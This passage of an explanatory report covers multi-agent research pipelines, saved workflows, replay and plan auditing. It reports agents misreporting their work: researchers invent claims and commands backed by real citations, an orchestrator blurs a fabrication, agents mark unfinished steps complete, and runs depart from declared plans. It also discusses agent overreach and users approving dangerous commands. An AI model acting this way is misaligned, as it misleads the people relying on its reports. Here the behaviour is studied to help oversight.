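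Combining pages too early also causes problems. AI-Q's search service returned extracts from individual pages and a combined summary of each query's results. Hirsch and colleagues found far more mistakes in the summaries than in the extracts. They cannot fully separate the effect of combining pages from that of the model used, but keeping the extracts takes little effort and gives later stages more reliable material.

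### Cross-checking

The writer may use only claims that survive cross-checking. `/deep-research` ranks the extracted claims by importance and then by source quality, and sends at most 25 to the verifiers. Each verifier tries to refute the claim, searches for contradicting evidence, and votes against it if uncertain. The pipeline drops a claim if at least two of its three votes are against it.

In Balić's LoRA run, 16 pages yielded 77 claims. The verifiers checked 25 of them and confirmed 21, which the writer merged into seven findings. The run took about 13 minutes and 2.36 million tokens, and 75 of its 98 agents were verifiers. The verifiers are copies of one model, so they may make the same errors.

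The other 52 claims received no vote. The published script's final result lists the refuted claims but gives only counts of those extracted and checked. To find an unchecked claim, an inspector must go back to the readers' outputs. That may be worth doing, because the readers' grades determined which claims reached the verifiers, and nobody reviewed the grades.

Sometimes a verifier returns nothing, for example after a technical error. The early script counted any claim with fewer than two valid votes as refuted, so if every verifier had failed, it would have reported all the claims as refuted. Anthropic's current documentation, *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*, describes a better rule. The report lists such claims as unverified, so readers can distinguish them from claims that failed a check.

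### Writing and attaching citations

The writer has to condense the accepted claims without changing them. In the earlier version of NVIDIA's *Deep Researcher Agent*, the orchestrator writes the report itself after updating a draft over several rounds of research. The newer version uses a separate writer that has no search tools. This writer reads the plan, the research notes and the list of captured sources, then saves its report as a file. The plan and notes are files too, so an inspector can compare the writer's input with its output.

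If the writer's file is missing, the software accepts a report from the orchestrator's last message, provided it has at least 400 characters and a heading. An inspector should therefore check which agent wrote the report before comparing it with the notes.

A pipeline can attach citations to claims at the reading stage and keep them attached, or an agent can add them at the end, as Anthropic's citation agent does. Adding them at the end saves the writer some bookkeeping, but the agent looks for a passage that supports a sentence, which may not be the passage the sentence came from.

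NVIDIA's AI-Q adds a citation check in ordinary code. The software records every address that the search tools return, then removes any citation that matches none of them. It keeps a list of the removed citations with a reason for each, so an inspector can see where the writer may have invented a link. The documentation describes removing only the citation, so an unsupported statement can remain in the report.

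The check also accepts an address that lies below a retrieved one, so a link to a subpage may pass even if no agent retrieved that subpage. Because the check compares only addresses, a citation to a retrieved page passes whether or not the page supports the sentence.

### How content and citations get lost between agents

By the time a fact reaches the brief, several models may have rewritten it. Hirsch and colleagues compare this to a game of telephone, in which a message changes as players whisper it down a line. Losses accumulate from one handoff to the next.

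The simplest loss is a dropped citation. One AI-Q researcher noted that Berkshire Hathaway expected to keep most of its major holdings regardless of price, and cited the company's 1992 letter to shareholders. The orchestrator paraphrased the note correctly but left out the citation. The statement was true, but a reader of the report had no way to find the evidence, which was in the trace.

MS-Agent has an unusual version of this fault. Its agents cite one another's notes by short codes, and each note lists its source web pages. The orchestrator is supposed to replace the codes with links to those pages, but some codes remain in the final report, where readers can't tell what they refer to.

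A claim can also have citations that don't support it. In one AI-Q run, the search service summarised articles about a new United States Space Force office for operations near the Moon. The summary included commitments to share tracking data, which none of the articles mentioned. A researcher repeated the commitments with links to two of the articles, and the orchestrator put the claim in the report with three links. The orchestrator's sentence matched its notes and the researcher's note matched the summary, so a reader can find the error only by comparing the summary with the original pages.

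Condensing can even make a fabrication harder to notice. Another researcher made up a procedure, with commands, for scheduling the size of a computing cluster on Google's cloud, and cited a real documentation page. Anyone who tried the commands would have found the problem. The orchestrator reduced the commands to a general remark about scheduled limits and kept the link, so the report repeated the fabrication in a vaguer, more plausible form.

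One remedy is to pass on original text instead of rewritten notes. Hirsch and colleagues tried this in AI-Q by replacing the researchers' notes with extracts from the pages they cited. On 50 questions, citation recall (the share of statements needing a citation that are supported by the sources they cite) rose from 64.5% to 69.7%. Each figure has a standard error of about four points, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but report quality did not measurably fall.

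### A worked example

The following run is an invented example. It uses real sources and dates, but no system produced the plan, log or brief. The user asks, "From what date must high-risk AI systems in the EU keep automatic logs?"

The question needs a reference date, because the law has changed, and a scope, because a system can count as high-risk by two routes under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. Either its use falls in an area listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, or it belongs to a product covered by the laws listed in Annex I. The fixed question is: "As the law stands on 5 December 2026, from what date do the AI Act's duties on automatic logs apply, for each route?"

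The plan has four lines:

1. Find the articles that require automatic logs and the sections that contain them.
2. Find the dates on which those sections were first due to apply.
3. Look for amendments, and accept a new date only from the official text.
4. Check for exceptions, including systems already on the market.

A search might well turn up the old dates first. Prighter's *Chapter 13 (Art. 102 — 113)* reproduces the original Article 113, which sets a general date of 2 August 2026 and a date of 2 August 2027 for the product route. A notice from Leaseurope, a leasing trade body, reports that the EU has adopted new dates but not yet published them. The third line of the plan then leads to the official text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which appeared on 24 July 2026 and is in force.

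The evidence log looks like this. A working version would also contain the wording of each passage.

| Row | Claim | Source | Source date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically, and providers must keep the logs. These duties are in Sections 2 and 3 of Chapter III. | AI Act, Articles 12 and 19 | June 2024 | Current |
| 2 | The duties apply from 2 August 2026, or 2 August 2027 for the product route. | Original Article 113, as reproduced by Prighter | June 2024 | Overridden by row 4 |
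| 3 | The EU has adopted new dates, 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, but not yet published them. | Leaseurope | Mid-2026 | Dates confirmed by row 4 |
| 4 | Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III apply from 2 December 2027 (Annex III) and 2 August 2028 (Annex I). | Regulation 2026/1744, Article 1(40)(b) | July 2026 | Current; overrides row 2 |
| 5 | Systems already on the market are covered only if their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. | Regulation 2026/1744, Article 1(39)(a) | July 2026 | Current |
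| 6 | For products under Section B of Annex I, which now includes machinery, only a few articles apply, and Articles 12 and 19 are not among them. | Regulation 2026/1744, Articles 1(2)(a) and 1(41) | July 2026 | Current; added during cross-checking |

Row 4 overrides row 2 because it amends the same article. Recency alone would not be enough, since a blog post from last week may still repeat the old date. Agreement between websites would not be enough either. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, also gives 2 December 2027 for Annex III, but it was presumably summarising the same amendment, so it adds little independent support.

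The brief needs three sentences:

> The AI Act's duties on automatic logs apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems in the areas listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by the product laws in Section A of Annex I (rows 1, 4 and 6). These dates replace the original ones, 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027 (rows 2 and 4). A system on the market before its date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case (row 5).

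Several of the faults described above could have spoiled this brief. The clause that sets the new dates is near the end of the regulation, well past the first 50,000 characters, so a summariser with MS-Agent's limit would not have reached it. It also names sections of the Act but never mentions logs, so without row 1, a reader who followed the citation would find the right dates but no sign that they concern logging.

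Row 6 corrects an error that a check against row 4 alone would miss. A first draft might have said that the 2028 date covers all Annex I products, as row 4 appears to support. A verifier looking for exceptions would find that another part of the same regulation exempts machinery and the other Section B products from the logging duties. The brief therefore refers only to Section A.

Outdated evidence is the hardest of these faults to detect from the brief alone. A brief that gave 2 August 2026 and linked to Prighter's copy of Article 113 would pass both AI-Q's address check and a careful comparison of the sentence with the page. To find the mistake, a checker would have to search for a later amendment, as the third line of the plan requires.

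## Saving a workflow so that it can be run again

The brief in the worked example will go out of date if the EU changes the AI Act again, so the user may want to ask the same question next year. A developer who saves parts of the pipeline doesn't have to rebuild it, but which parts they save determines how much of the run repeats.

### What can be saved

Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code distinguishes four things that can be saved. A worker definition describes one kind of subagent, such as a reader that extracts claims from a page. A skill is a folder of written instructions for a class of tasks, sometimes with programs and reference files. A team definition sets up a lead agent and the agents it supervises. A script orchestrates the agents by specifying which ones start, in what order, and what happens to their results.

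Saving only a worker, a skill or a team still leaves a model to choose each next step. Models also differ in how well they follow written instructions. *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely models followed a skill on coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.0, while Kimi K2.6 and three other models scored between 57 and 60. A script fixes the order of the steps, but each agent can still misread its own prompt.

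### A script of a few lines

Claude writes the scripts for Claude Code's dynamic workflows in the programming language JavaScript, and a separate program, the runtime, executes them. This invented example checks a finished brief:

```javascript
export const meta = {
  name: 'check-brief',
  description: 'Check each cited statement in a brief',
}

const brief = await agent(`List the cited statements in ${args.file}.`, {
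  schema: {
    type: 'object',
    required: ['statements'],
    properties: {
      statements: { type: 'array', items: { type: 'string' } },
    },
  },
})

const verdicts = await pipeline(brief.statements, s =>
  agent(`As of ${args.today}, does the cited source support this? ${s}`),
)

return brief.statements.map((s, i) => ({ statement: s, verdict: verdicts[i] }))
```

The user supplies a file name and a date as inputs, `args`, when starting the workflow. The first `agent()` call starts a subagent that lists the brief's cited statements. Its `schema` requires the output to be an object whose `statements` field holds a list of strings. `pipeline()` then starts one subagent per statement, and the last line pairs each statement with its verdict.

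The required format lets the script use the answer without interpreting prose. Claude Code checks the subagent's output against the schema, and the call fails with an error if the output still doesn't match after five attempts. *How to build deep research agents using Temporal and Braintrust* (Bergman, 2026) describes a research pipeline that similarly validates every handoff between agents. These checks cover only the form of an answer, so the first subagent could leave out half the statements and still return a valid list.

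If a checker fails permanently, its verdict is the empty value `null`. The last line pairs each statement with its verdict, so a reader can see which one was not checked. A sample script in Anthropic's documentation, which audits a list of files, instead removes empty results before it returns, so someone who reads only the returned list would not notice that an audit had failed.

The script cannot open files or run commands itself, so the subagents do all the work on the brief. Claude Code saves each run's script to a file. The user can read the script before approving the run, compare it with an earlier run's script, or edit it and relaunch.

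After a successful run, the user can save the script as a command, either privately or in the project's folder, which shares it with everyone who copies the project. A developer can also distribute it inside a skill. For more flexibility, Anthropic suggests prompting Claude to treat such a script as a template. Claude may then change it, so an inspector should compare the saved script with the one that ran.

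### Resuming an interrupted run

Starting a large job over wastes a lot of work. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* describes how Jarred Sumner moved Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from one programming language to another in eleven days, using hundreds of agents in parallel to write about 750,000 lines. Claude Code saves each agent's result as a run progresses. When the user relaunches an interrupted run, the runtime uses a process called replay, in which it goes through the script again and returns the saved results of finished agents instead of rerunning them.

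Replay works only if the script makes the same calls as before. If a script started an extra reviewer whenever a random number was above 0.5, the first launch might start the reviewer and the second might not, and the later calls would no longer match the saved results. A prompt that contained the current time would also change with every launch. Claude Code therefore raises an error if a script tries to read the clock or draw a random number. The example above takes the date from `args` instead.

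Suppose a script starts agents A, B, C and D in that order, and B fails while the others finish. On relaunch, the runtime returns A's saved result and runs B, C and D again. The same happens if the user edits B's prompt or stops only B, since stopping a single agent counts as a failure. If the user reorders the script to start A, C, B and D, again only A's result is kept, because the second agent has changed. Stopping the whole run doesn't count as a failure, so finished agents keep their results unless their prompts change, while agents that were still working start over.

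The rule wastes work when C and D do not depend on B, but it protects against keeping results that relied on B's failed attempt, for example because C read a file that B left half written. C's second result may differ from its first, so a log should keep both and mark which one the workflow used.

Saved results stay with the session that produced them. A colleague who runs the saved command gets the script but none of the results, so every agent starts over.

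### Temporal and LangGraph

Programmers call this technique durable execution, and they also use it for ordinary software. Temporal, a system built for the purpose, rebuilds an interrupted workflow by running its code again from the beginning. It logs each step the code requests and its result. During replay, it compares each request with the log and returns the recorded result instead of repeating the step. Temporal's *Event History walkthrough with the Python SDK* gives the example of a pizza order, where sending the bill is one of the logged steps, so replay doesn't bill the customer twice.

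The walkthrough also shows how a random number breaks replay. A program waits four hours before running a report if a random number is at least 50. In the first run the number is 84, so the log records a wait. During replay it is 14, so the code skips the wait and requests the report immediately. The request doesn't match the log, so replay cannot continue. A language model's answers are also unpredictable, so Temporal tells developers to call models only inside activities, the steps whose results it saves.

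If a prompt has been edited, Claude Code reruns the agent with the new prompt and all later agents. In Temporal, by contrast, new arguments to an activity have no effect if the log already contains that step, according to *Workflow Determinism*, a page on Temporal's community forum. Someone who inspects a run by reading the current code could therefore see a prompt that did not produce the recorded answer, so they need the arguments stored with the run.

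LangGraph, a framework for building agents from connected steps called nodes, resumes an interrupted run at the start of the node where it stopped. According to LangChain's *Durable execution*, anything the node had already done, such as sending a message, can happen again unless the developer wraps it in a task, whose result LangGraph saves. The developer can also have LangGraph save progress before each new step starts, or while the next step runs, which carries a small risk of losing data in a crash. The fastest mode saves only when the run ends or pauses for a person, so a crash leaves no intermediate results to resume from or inspect.

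### Why the same script gives different output

Running a saved script again calls the models again, and their output may differ. In the example, the first subagent might list 30 statements today and 28 tomorrow, and the script would then start two fewer checkers.

Developers also lose access to models. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills*, ran most of their experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex but used GPT-5.4 for the last set because they could no longer get the earlier model. They warn readers not to compare the two sets of experiments directly. The model a workflow uses can change even if nobody edits the script. A Claude Code workflow uses the model selected in the user's session if nothing else specifies one, and Claude Code substitutes another model if an organisation blocks the one named in the script.

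To compare two runs, a developer needs a record of at least:

- the script and its inputs
- the exact text of every prompt, worker definition and skill
- the full identifier of the model that answered each call, and settings such as reasoning effort
- the version and settings of the harness
- the tools and the data they returned, including copies of web pages

A change in any of these can alter the result. For example, *AgentScript-Eval* (2026), which tests models on a specialised business programming language, reports that Claude Opus's score fell from 28% to 14% with a revised set of skills. In Li, Liu and colleagues' *SkillsBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 with the same skills solved 61.2% of tasks in the Claude Code harness and 53.1% in OpenHands, an open-source harness. Updating a harness can also change the result. Claude Code used to let Claude choose any number of agents by default,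 but since version 2.1.219 it has advised Claude to aim for a limited number, so the same request may now produce a smaller workflow.

An easy way to show that two runs used the same text is to record its hash, a short code that is computed from a file and changes when the file does. In *Procedural Memory Under Change*, Yanze Cao (2026) recorded the model, its settings and a hash of the saved procedure for a set of shopping tests. Cao kept no hashes for earlier work on six versions of a web shop, and so can report only that there is no record of the procedure changing.

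Answers vary between runs even when the versions match, so a single pair of runs is not a fair comparison. Li and colleagues ran every task three times, even though they had set their models to the least random sampling.

### Whether saved procedures improve results

Saved procedures might also make agents better at their tasks. An early study, *Agent Workflow Memory* (2024), had agents extract recurring routines from past runs and reuse them on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites. Their success rate rose by 12 percentage points, a relative increase of 51%. It was also 7.6% higher, in relative terms, than the rate for a system that used workflows written by people. Models were much weaker in 2024, so these gains may not carry over to current ones.

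Li and colleagues provide the most favourable recent evidence. They tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks, with and without skills that people had selected for each task. The average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved. Short and medium-length skills added about 20 percentage points and the longest added only 0.7, but just five tasks had skills that long. The benchmark probably overstates the benefit of a typical skill, because it uses high-quality skills and excludes tasks on which skills made no measurable difference.

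Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, made the conditions more realistic. They used 84 tasks from the same benchmark and a collection of 34,000 public skills. Claude Opus 4.6 did worse as it had to do more of the selection itself:

| Skills available to the agent | Pass rate |
|---|---:|
| Selected skills, with an instruction to load them all | 55.4% |
| Selected skills, which the agent may ignore | 51.2% |
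| Selected skills mixed with distracting ones | 43.5% |
| Results of its own search, with the selected skills in the collection | 40.1% |
| Results of its own search, without them | 38.4% |
| None | 35.4% |

Two weaker models did slightly worse with the skills they found in that last search than with no skills. A saved procedure is therefore more useful if the developer tells the agent when to load it.

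Some public skills do harm even when people match them to the project. *Signal or Noise?* (Yang and Fan, 2026) tested 31 of them on web-development tasks with four models. Average pass rates fell by 1.3 to 4.2 points, and token use rose by 72% to 394%. For two of the models, an irrelevant skill of the same length produced most or all of the same drop, so the extra text seems to have been the problem. The experiment put the skill's main file into every prompt, which is a harsher test than letting an agent open the file when needed.

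Results also transferred poorly between models. One database skill raised Claude Sonnet 4's score on a project by 33 points but lowered the scores of two other models by 22 points each.

### Procedures written by models

Li and colleagues also asked agents to write their own skills. One agent read the task and wrote skills without solving it, and a fresh agent then attempted the task with only those skills. Pass rates were 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills, whereas skills selected by people had raised them by 18.2 to 24.8 points on the same three combinations of model and harness. *SoK* (2026) quotes a loss of only 1.3 points from an earlier version of the benchmark, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

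In 10 of 12 audited runs with OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, the second agent never mentioned or opened the new skills. In another case, a skill listed the wrong unit, millimetres, for a 3D scan, and the agent submitted a mass that was off by a factor of about a thousand. This example is doubtful, though, because the benchmark's checker now accepts the millimetre reading too.

Models seem to write better procedures when they have evidence to work from:

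- Jiang and colleagues turned records of earlier runs into skills. Agents succeeded 61.9% of the time with these skills, 59.1% with no help and 55.9% with cleaned-up records of the same runs. The source runs mattered a great deal. In one set of terminal tasks, Codex succeeded 59% of the time without help, 75% with skills drawn from five successful runs, and 52% with skills drawn from five failed ones.
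- *Grounded Skill Synthesis from Code at Scale for Agentic Intelligence* (2026) derived skills from existing code. Agents used them to review their answers, and did better than with the same review alone in 57 of 72 comparisons. Average scores rose by 2.3 to 7.4 points.
- *Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?* (2026) had a model write skills from records of developers' past work. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 65.3 to 67.6 at low reasoning effort and fell from 68.6 to 66.7 at high effort. Both changes are within the reported variation.

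The study by Li and colleagues is the only one of these recent studies to compare skills written by models with skills selected by people on the same tasks. The skills selected by people clearly performed better, but the agents had to write theirs without first attempting the task. A developer who saves a procedure after several successful runs is in a better position to write a useful skill.

A procedure that worked in the past may no longer apply. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory in language models, points out that a saved procedure leaves out the evidence that justified it. For example, an agent might take a shortcut that worked on only one test and save it as a general method. The survey recommends testing procedures, keeping their versions, retiring old ones and allowing a return to an earlier version.

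An outdated procedure does not always cause errors. Cao gave a small model a routine that adds up the cheapest item in each category, then introduced a discount that made a different pair cheaper. The model found the cheaper pair every time, but the prompt contained all the prices and rules, which made the mismatch easy to detect. Agents did worse in the longer tasks that Jiang and colleagues studied, misapplying or ignoring a skill in 10% of runs. Yang and Fan advise developers to retest a skill whenever it, the project or the model changes.

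## Short written plans and how to check a run against them

A user who updates the AI Act brief next year will want to know whether the agents did the work the question requires. The user can approve a written plan before the run and compare it with the trace afterwards.

### What a plan line contains

A useful plan line states the step, the question it answers, the product expected, the tools allowed and the condition for stopping. The following invented plan, for updating the brief, is more detailed than the four lines in the original example:

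| Step | Question | Product | Tools | Stop when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Find amendments | Has the EU amended the AI Act since 5 December 2026? | List of amending acts | Search of the EU's official journal | The search covers every month since then |
| 2. Read them | Does any of them change the logging duties or dates? | Quoted passages | Page reader | Every act has a passage or a "no change" |
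| 3. Update the evidence log | Which rows are still current? | Log with new statuses | File editor | Every row has a status |
| 4. Check a second source | Does AKOS, Slovenia's regulator, give the same dates? | Dates with a quotation | Page reader | The agent has read AKOS's page |
| 5. Revise the brief | From what dates do the duties now apply? | New brief | File editor | Every sentence cites a current row |

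The questions help a reviewer notice what the plan leaves out, and the products let an auditor check whether each step happened. Without a stopping condition, an agent could end step 1 after a single search or keep searching indefinitely.

Microsoft's research prototype Magentic-UI uses a simpler format, in which each step of a plan has a title, some details and the name of the agent that will do the work (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, *Magentic-UI*, 2025). The median plan had two steps on three of the paper's four benchmarks.

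Short plans are easier to review because a reader can compare every line with the request. When 12 people tried Magentic-UI, five found its plans wordy or complained that single steps combined several ideas. Combined steps also make it harder to check a run against the plan, since an agent may complete only part of a step.

A plan can also be too coarse. If "research changes to the AI Act" replaced steps 1, 2 and 4, the user couldn't tell whether the agent would consult the official text. Almost any search would match that line, so comparing the trace with the plan would reveal very little. The agent carrying out the plan also has to guess what a vague line means, which *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) describes as a common cause of failure in teams of agents.

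How long a plan should be depends on the task. In *Cocoa*, Feng, Pu and colleagues (2024) tested a document editor in which researchers and an agent write and carry out plans together. Participants liked having a full plan for literature reviews, but a few preferred to plan one step at a time when brainstorming, because each step depended on the result of the one before.

### Prose, task lists and scripts

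A plan is easiest to read and edit when it is written in prose. Mozannar and colleagues chose prose plans for Magentic-UI because plans written as programs, though more flexible, would be harder for users to understand. But in an ordinary agent loop, a prose plan is only text in the context window, and the model may depart from it at any point.

A task list that the agent updates also shows progress. Claude Code displays the list for each workflow agent that keeps one. But the agent declares the statuses itself, so it can mark step 3 as complete while half the rows in the evidence log still have no status.

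Only a script binds the order of the steps. Each agent can still skip part of its own step.

Developers can combine the forms by having code work through a prose plan. Magentic-UI's code tracks the current step and moves on when a model judges that step complete. The code sets the order, but a step can still end too early if the model wrongly judges it complete.

### Approval before a run

Before Claude Code runs a workflow, it can show the user a list of the planned phases. The user can start the run, cancel it or read the script first. For a saved or built-in workflow, the user can also turn off the prompt for future runs in the same project. Whether the prompt appears at all depends on the permission mode, as Anthropic's documentation explains:

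| Permission mode | When the prompt appears |
|---|---|
| Manual or accept edits | Every run, unless the user has turned it off for that workflow |
| Auto | First launch only, or never if the "ultracode" setting is on |
| Bypass permissions | Never |
| Non-interactive runs | Never; permission rules or other software decide whether the workflow may start |

In auto mode, a classifier rather than the user reviews the agents' actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans have used it by default since 14 August. Someone who keeps the default therefore approves one workflow, and later ones start without an approval prompt. With ultracode on, Claude plans a workflow for every substantial task, and the user doesn't see even the first prompt.

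A list of phases also reveals little about what the agents will do. A phase called "Verify" could contain a careful check or one vague instruction, and only the script shows which. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes the same problem with individual commands. Approving a routine-looking request to run `python3 setup.py` allows whatever code is in that file to run.

Users may also want to approve the results of one stage before the next begins. A Claude Code workflow cannot stop for this approval because it takes no user input while it runs. It pauses by itself only when an agent needs permission for an action or the account reaches its usage limit. Anthropic therefore advises running each stage as its own workflow.

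For the updated brief, the first workflow could run steps 1 and 2 and return the quoted passages. The user would remove any irrelevant ones and give the rest to a second workflow as input. This works even if auto mode skips the approval prompt, because the first workflow has already ended. The user should still tell Claude to wait, because Claude may run several workflows in a row for one request when ultracode is on.

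Cocoa lets users pause after any step. Two participants used this to check and prune a list of papers before the agent continued. One of them wanted to avoid paying to run the later steps twice.

### Whether people review plans carefully

People edit plans when a study lets them. Seven of the 12 Magentic-UI participants changed a plan before the run, usually to add their own preferences. In Cocoa's lab study, 16 researchers working on questions from their own projects edited 28 of 86 steps (33%) and reassigned 15 (17%) between themselves and the agent. They rated Cocoa easier to steer than a chat interface with the same agent (median 4 out of 5, compared with 3). Ratings for ease of use and general usefulness did not differ significantly. Because Cocoa also let them edit results and rerun steps, the study cannot show how much the plans contributed.

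It is less clear that reviewing plans improves results. Mozannar and colleagues tested Magentic-UI on 162 GAIA tasks with a language model playing the user. Accuracy rose from 30.3% to 51.9% when the simulated user had information about each task, including a correct plan written by a person. But the simulated user also helped during the run and supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, so better plans explain only part of the gain. Also, few real users would have a correct plan to compare with.

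*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a study of 248 people who used an agent for six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying by credit card. Taking part in planning and execution helped people correct faulty plans and errors, but in some tasks their edits made the plan worse. Taking part also did not teach them when to trust the agent, possibly because wrong plans looked plausible.

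Outside such studies, many people may approve plans without reading them, as they do with requests to approve single actions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of these requests, though most are probably harmless. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who were not working on their own projects, one request in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published these figures to support replacing manual approval with its classifier.

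In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), one group of participants approved 96 of the 238 requests (40%) in which an agent overstepped its task. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described giving up on reviewing agents' changes and logs because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of requests for single actions. This suggests that many people read the plans, but not that they find the faults. A user may reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach, or approve a faulty one because it looks sensible.

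Even a careful reader may struggle to predict which plans will work. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had a model grade plans for simulated household tasks. The correlation between a plan's grade and success on the task never exceeded 0.18. However, most average grades were close to the top of the scale, which makes a strong correlation less likely, and a person might judge plans better than that model did.

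Another remedy is to ask for approval less often. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Microsoft's proposal to send people only the actions that are uncertain or have a large impact for approval. Someone still has to decide which actions those are. In Magentic-UI, developers label each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible, and a model judges those labeled "possibly".

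Letting users write permission rules in advance seems less promising. Among the first 94 participants in the study on permission policies, user-written rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than approval requests did. Only 16 people were in the group that wrote rules, so the size of the difference is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 10 to 40 points).

The best-supported way to help people review plans is to make them think about the plans. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI-written plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step. One group had to identify an assumption behind at least one step, a second considered what would happen if a key step changed or failed, a third did both,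 and a fourth only clicked "Proceed".

Identifying assumptions reduced overreliance on the AI the most, without making the task more mentally demanding. But participants rated the question about a failed step as more helpful, so user ratings are a poor guide to which exercise works.

Displaying an agent's assumptions may not be enough. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. These participants were checking finished work, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

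The exercise would be useful for the plan above because step 4 depends on AKOS providing independent evidence, which is doubtful. A reviewer who noticed this could delete the step or choose a better source.

### Comparing the trace with the plan

A plan can help an auditor even if nobody read it before the run, because it was written before anyone knew the result and records what the agents were supposed to do. The auditor should compare the plan with the tool calls in the trace and the output of each step, since an agent's own task list may be wrong.

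Suppose the trace of the update contains 20 tool calls. Sixteen belong to steps 1, 2, 3 and 5, which all produced what the plan required. One is a failed attempt to open AKOS's page, which no longer exists. Two more calls find and read a European Commission page with the dates, and the last searches for the fines under the AI Act. Two measures describe this run:

- **Planned steps carried out:** 4 of 5, or 80%. Step 4 has no product.
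- **Actions that match no step:** 3 of 20, or 15%. These are the two calls for the Commission's page and the search for fines.

Both figures depend on how the plan divides the work. If steps 3 and 5 were one step, the first measure would be 3 of 4, or 75%, for the same run. Neither measure shows whether the agent did a step well. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) found a similar limit when people reviewed finished runs displayed as workflows. The display helped more clearly with errors in the workflow's structure than with mistakes inside a step, such as treating a fictional place as a European one.

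The two measures also ignore order. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) measure order for coding agents whose plan has four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it and validate the patch. They note when each phase first appears and find the largest set of phases that appear in the planned order. In one run, the phases, listed in plan order, first appeared at actions 5, 1, 8 and 10. The last three are in order, so the run scores 3 out of 4, or 75%.

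Deciding whether an action matches a step can be hard. Liu and colleagues had two people label 320 actions and compared their labels with those of an automatic method. Agreement was 0.99, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. But the sample contained only actions that the method had already assigned to one of the four phases, so it didn't test how well people recognise actions outside the plan.

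Oota and colleagues asked two people to judge whether 100 runs had followed more varied, model-written plans, and the two judges' agreement was only 0.35. An auditor should therefore have a second person score some of the runs, and treat a figure such as 80% as approximate if the plan is vague. Naming specific products and tools in each line of the plan should make runs easier to match.

### Recording a change of plan

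Departing from a plan is sometimes the right decision. In the example, AKOS's page was gone and the agent found a reasonable replacement, but the two measures count this as a missed step and two stray actions. A short entry in the log would explain it:

> **Change 1, after call 12.** Old step 4: check the dates on AKOS's page. New step 4: check the dates on the European Commission's page. Reason: AKOS's page no longer exists (call 12). Approved by: the user.

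The agent carried out all 5 steps of the revised plan, and only 1 of its 20 actions (5%) matches no step. The auditor should report the figures for both the original and revised plans, since the revised figures alone would hide the change. The auditor can follow the reference to call 12 in the trace to check the reason for the revision.

The agent should write the entry before taking the new actions, and the harness should timestamp it. Otherwise, the agent could take any actions and then revise the plan to match them.

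When the plan changes, the log should also keep the old step. Cocoa replaces outdated steps, but some participants wanted to keep them because the results could still be useful. Magentic-UI prompts the user to approve a new plan, but three participants still wanted changes to be more visible.

### How closely agents follow plans

Agents often depart from their plans when the code doesn't enforce them. Oota and colleagues gave three models their own plans as text and ran them in an ordinary agent loop. A run counted as following the plan if it completed every checkable step in order, even if it also took other actions. Across three benchmarks of household, web and coding tasks, 22% to 45% of runs met this standard in eight of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, and 12% did in the ninth. Each model followed its plan more often on a fourth benchmark, WebArena.

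Agents followed longer plans much less often. On the household tasks, they followed 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, but only 5% to 21% of those with six or seven. Some decline is inevitable because missing one step counts as failing to follow the whole plan. If an agent had an independent 85% chance of completing each step in order, it would follow 44% of five-step plans and 32% of seven-step plans. The measured decline is steeper, which is another reason to keep plans short.

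Oota and colleagues also built programs that enforce the structure of a plan. With one of these, DeepSeek-V4's success rate on the household tasks rose from 48% to 92%, but that program tries several plans and picks the best result, so it gets extra attempts. A program that works through one fixed plan reached 56%. On WebArena, the same program did worse than the ordinary loop (37% compared with 47%), so enforcing a plan can also prevent an agent from adapting.

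Enforcing the order of steps doesn't guarantee that the agent finishes them. On the household tasks, the fixed-plan program completed 86% to 93% of planned steps on average, depending on the model, but it completed every step before reaching the action limit in only 54% to 73% of tasks.

Liu and colleagues studied plans written by people rather than by the agent. They examined 21,120 runs by four models under eight conditions, including the standard four-phase plan, altered versions and no plan. All four models fixed more bugs with the standard plan than without one, and repeating the plan every five steps improved their results further.

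Incomplete plans led to worse results than no plan. Part of that effect came from DeepSeek-R1, which often produced unusable tool calls when the plan left out a phase, but other models also did worse.

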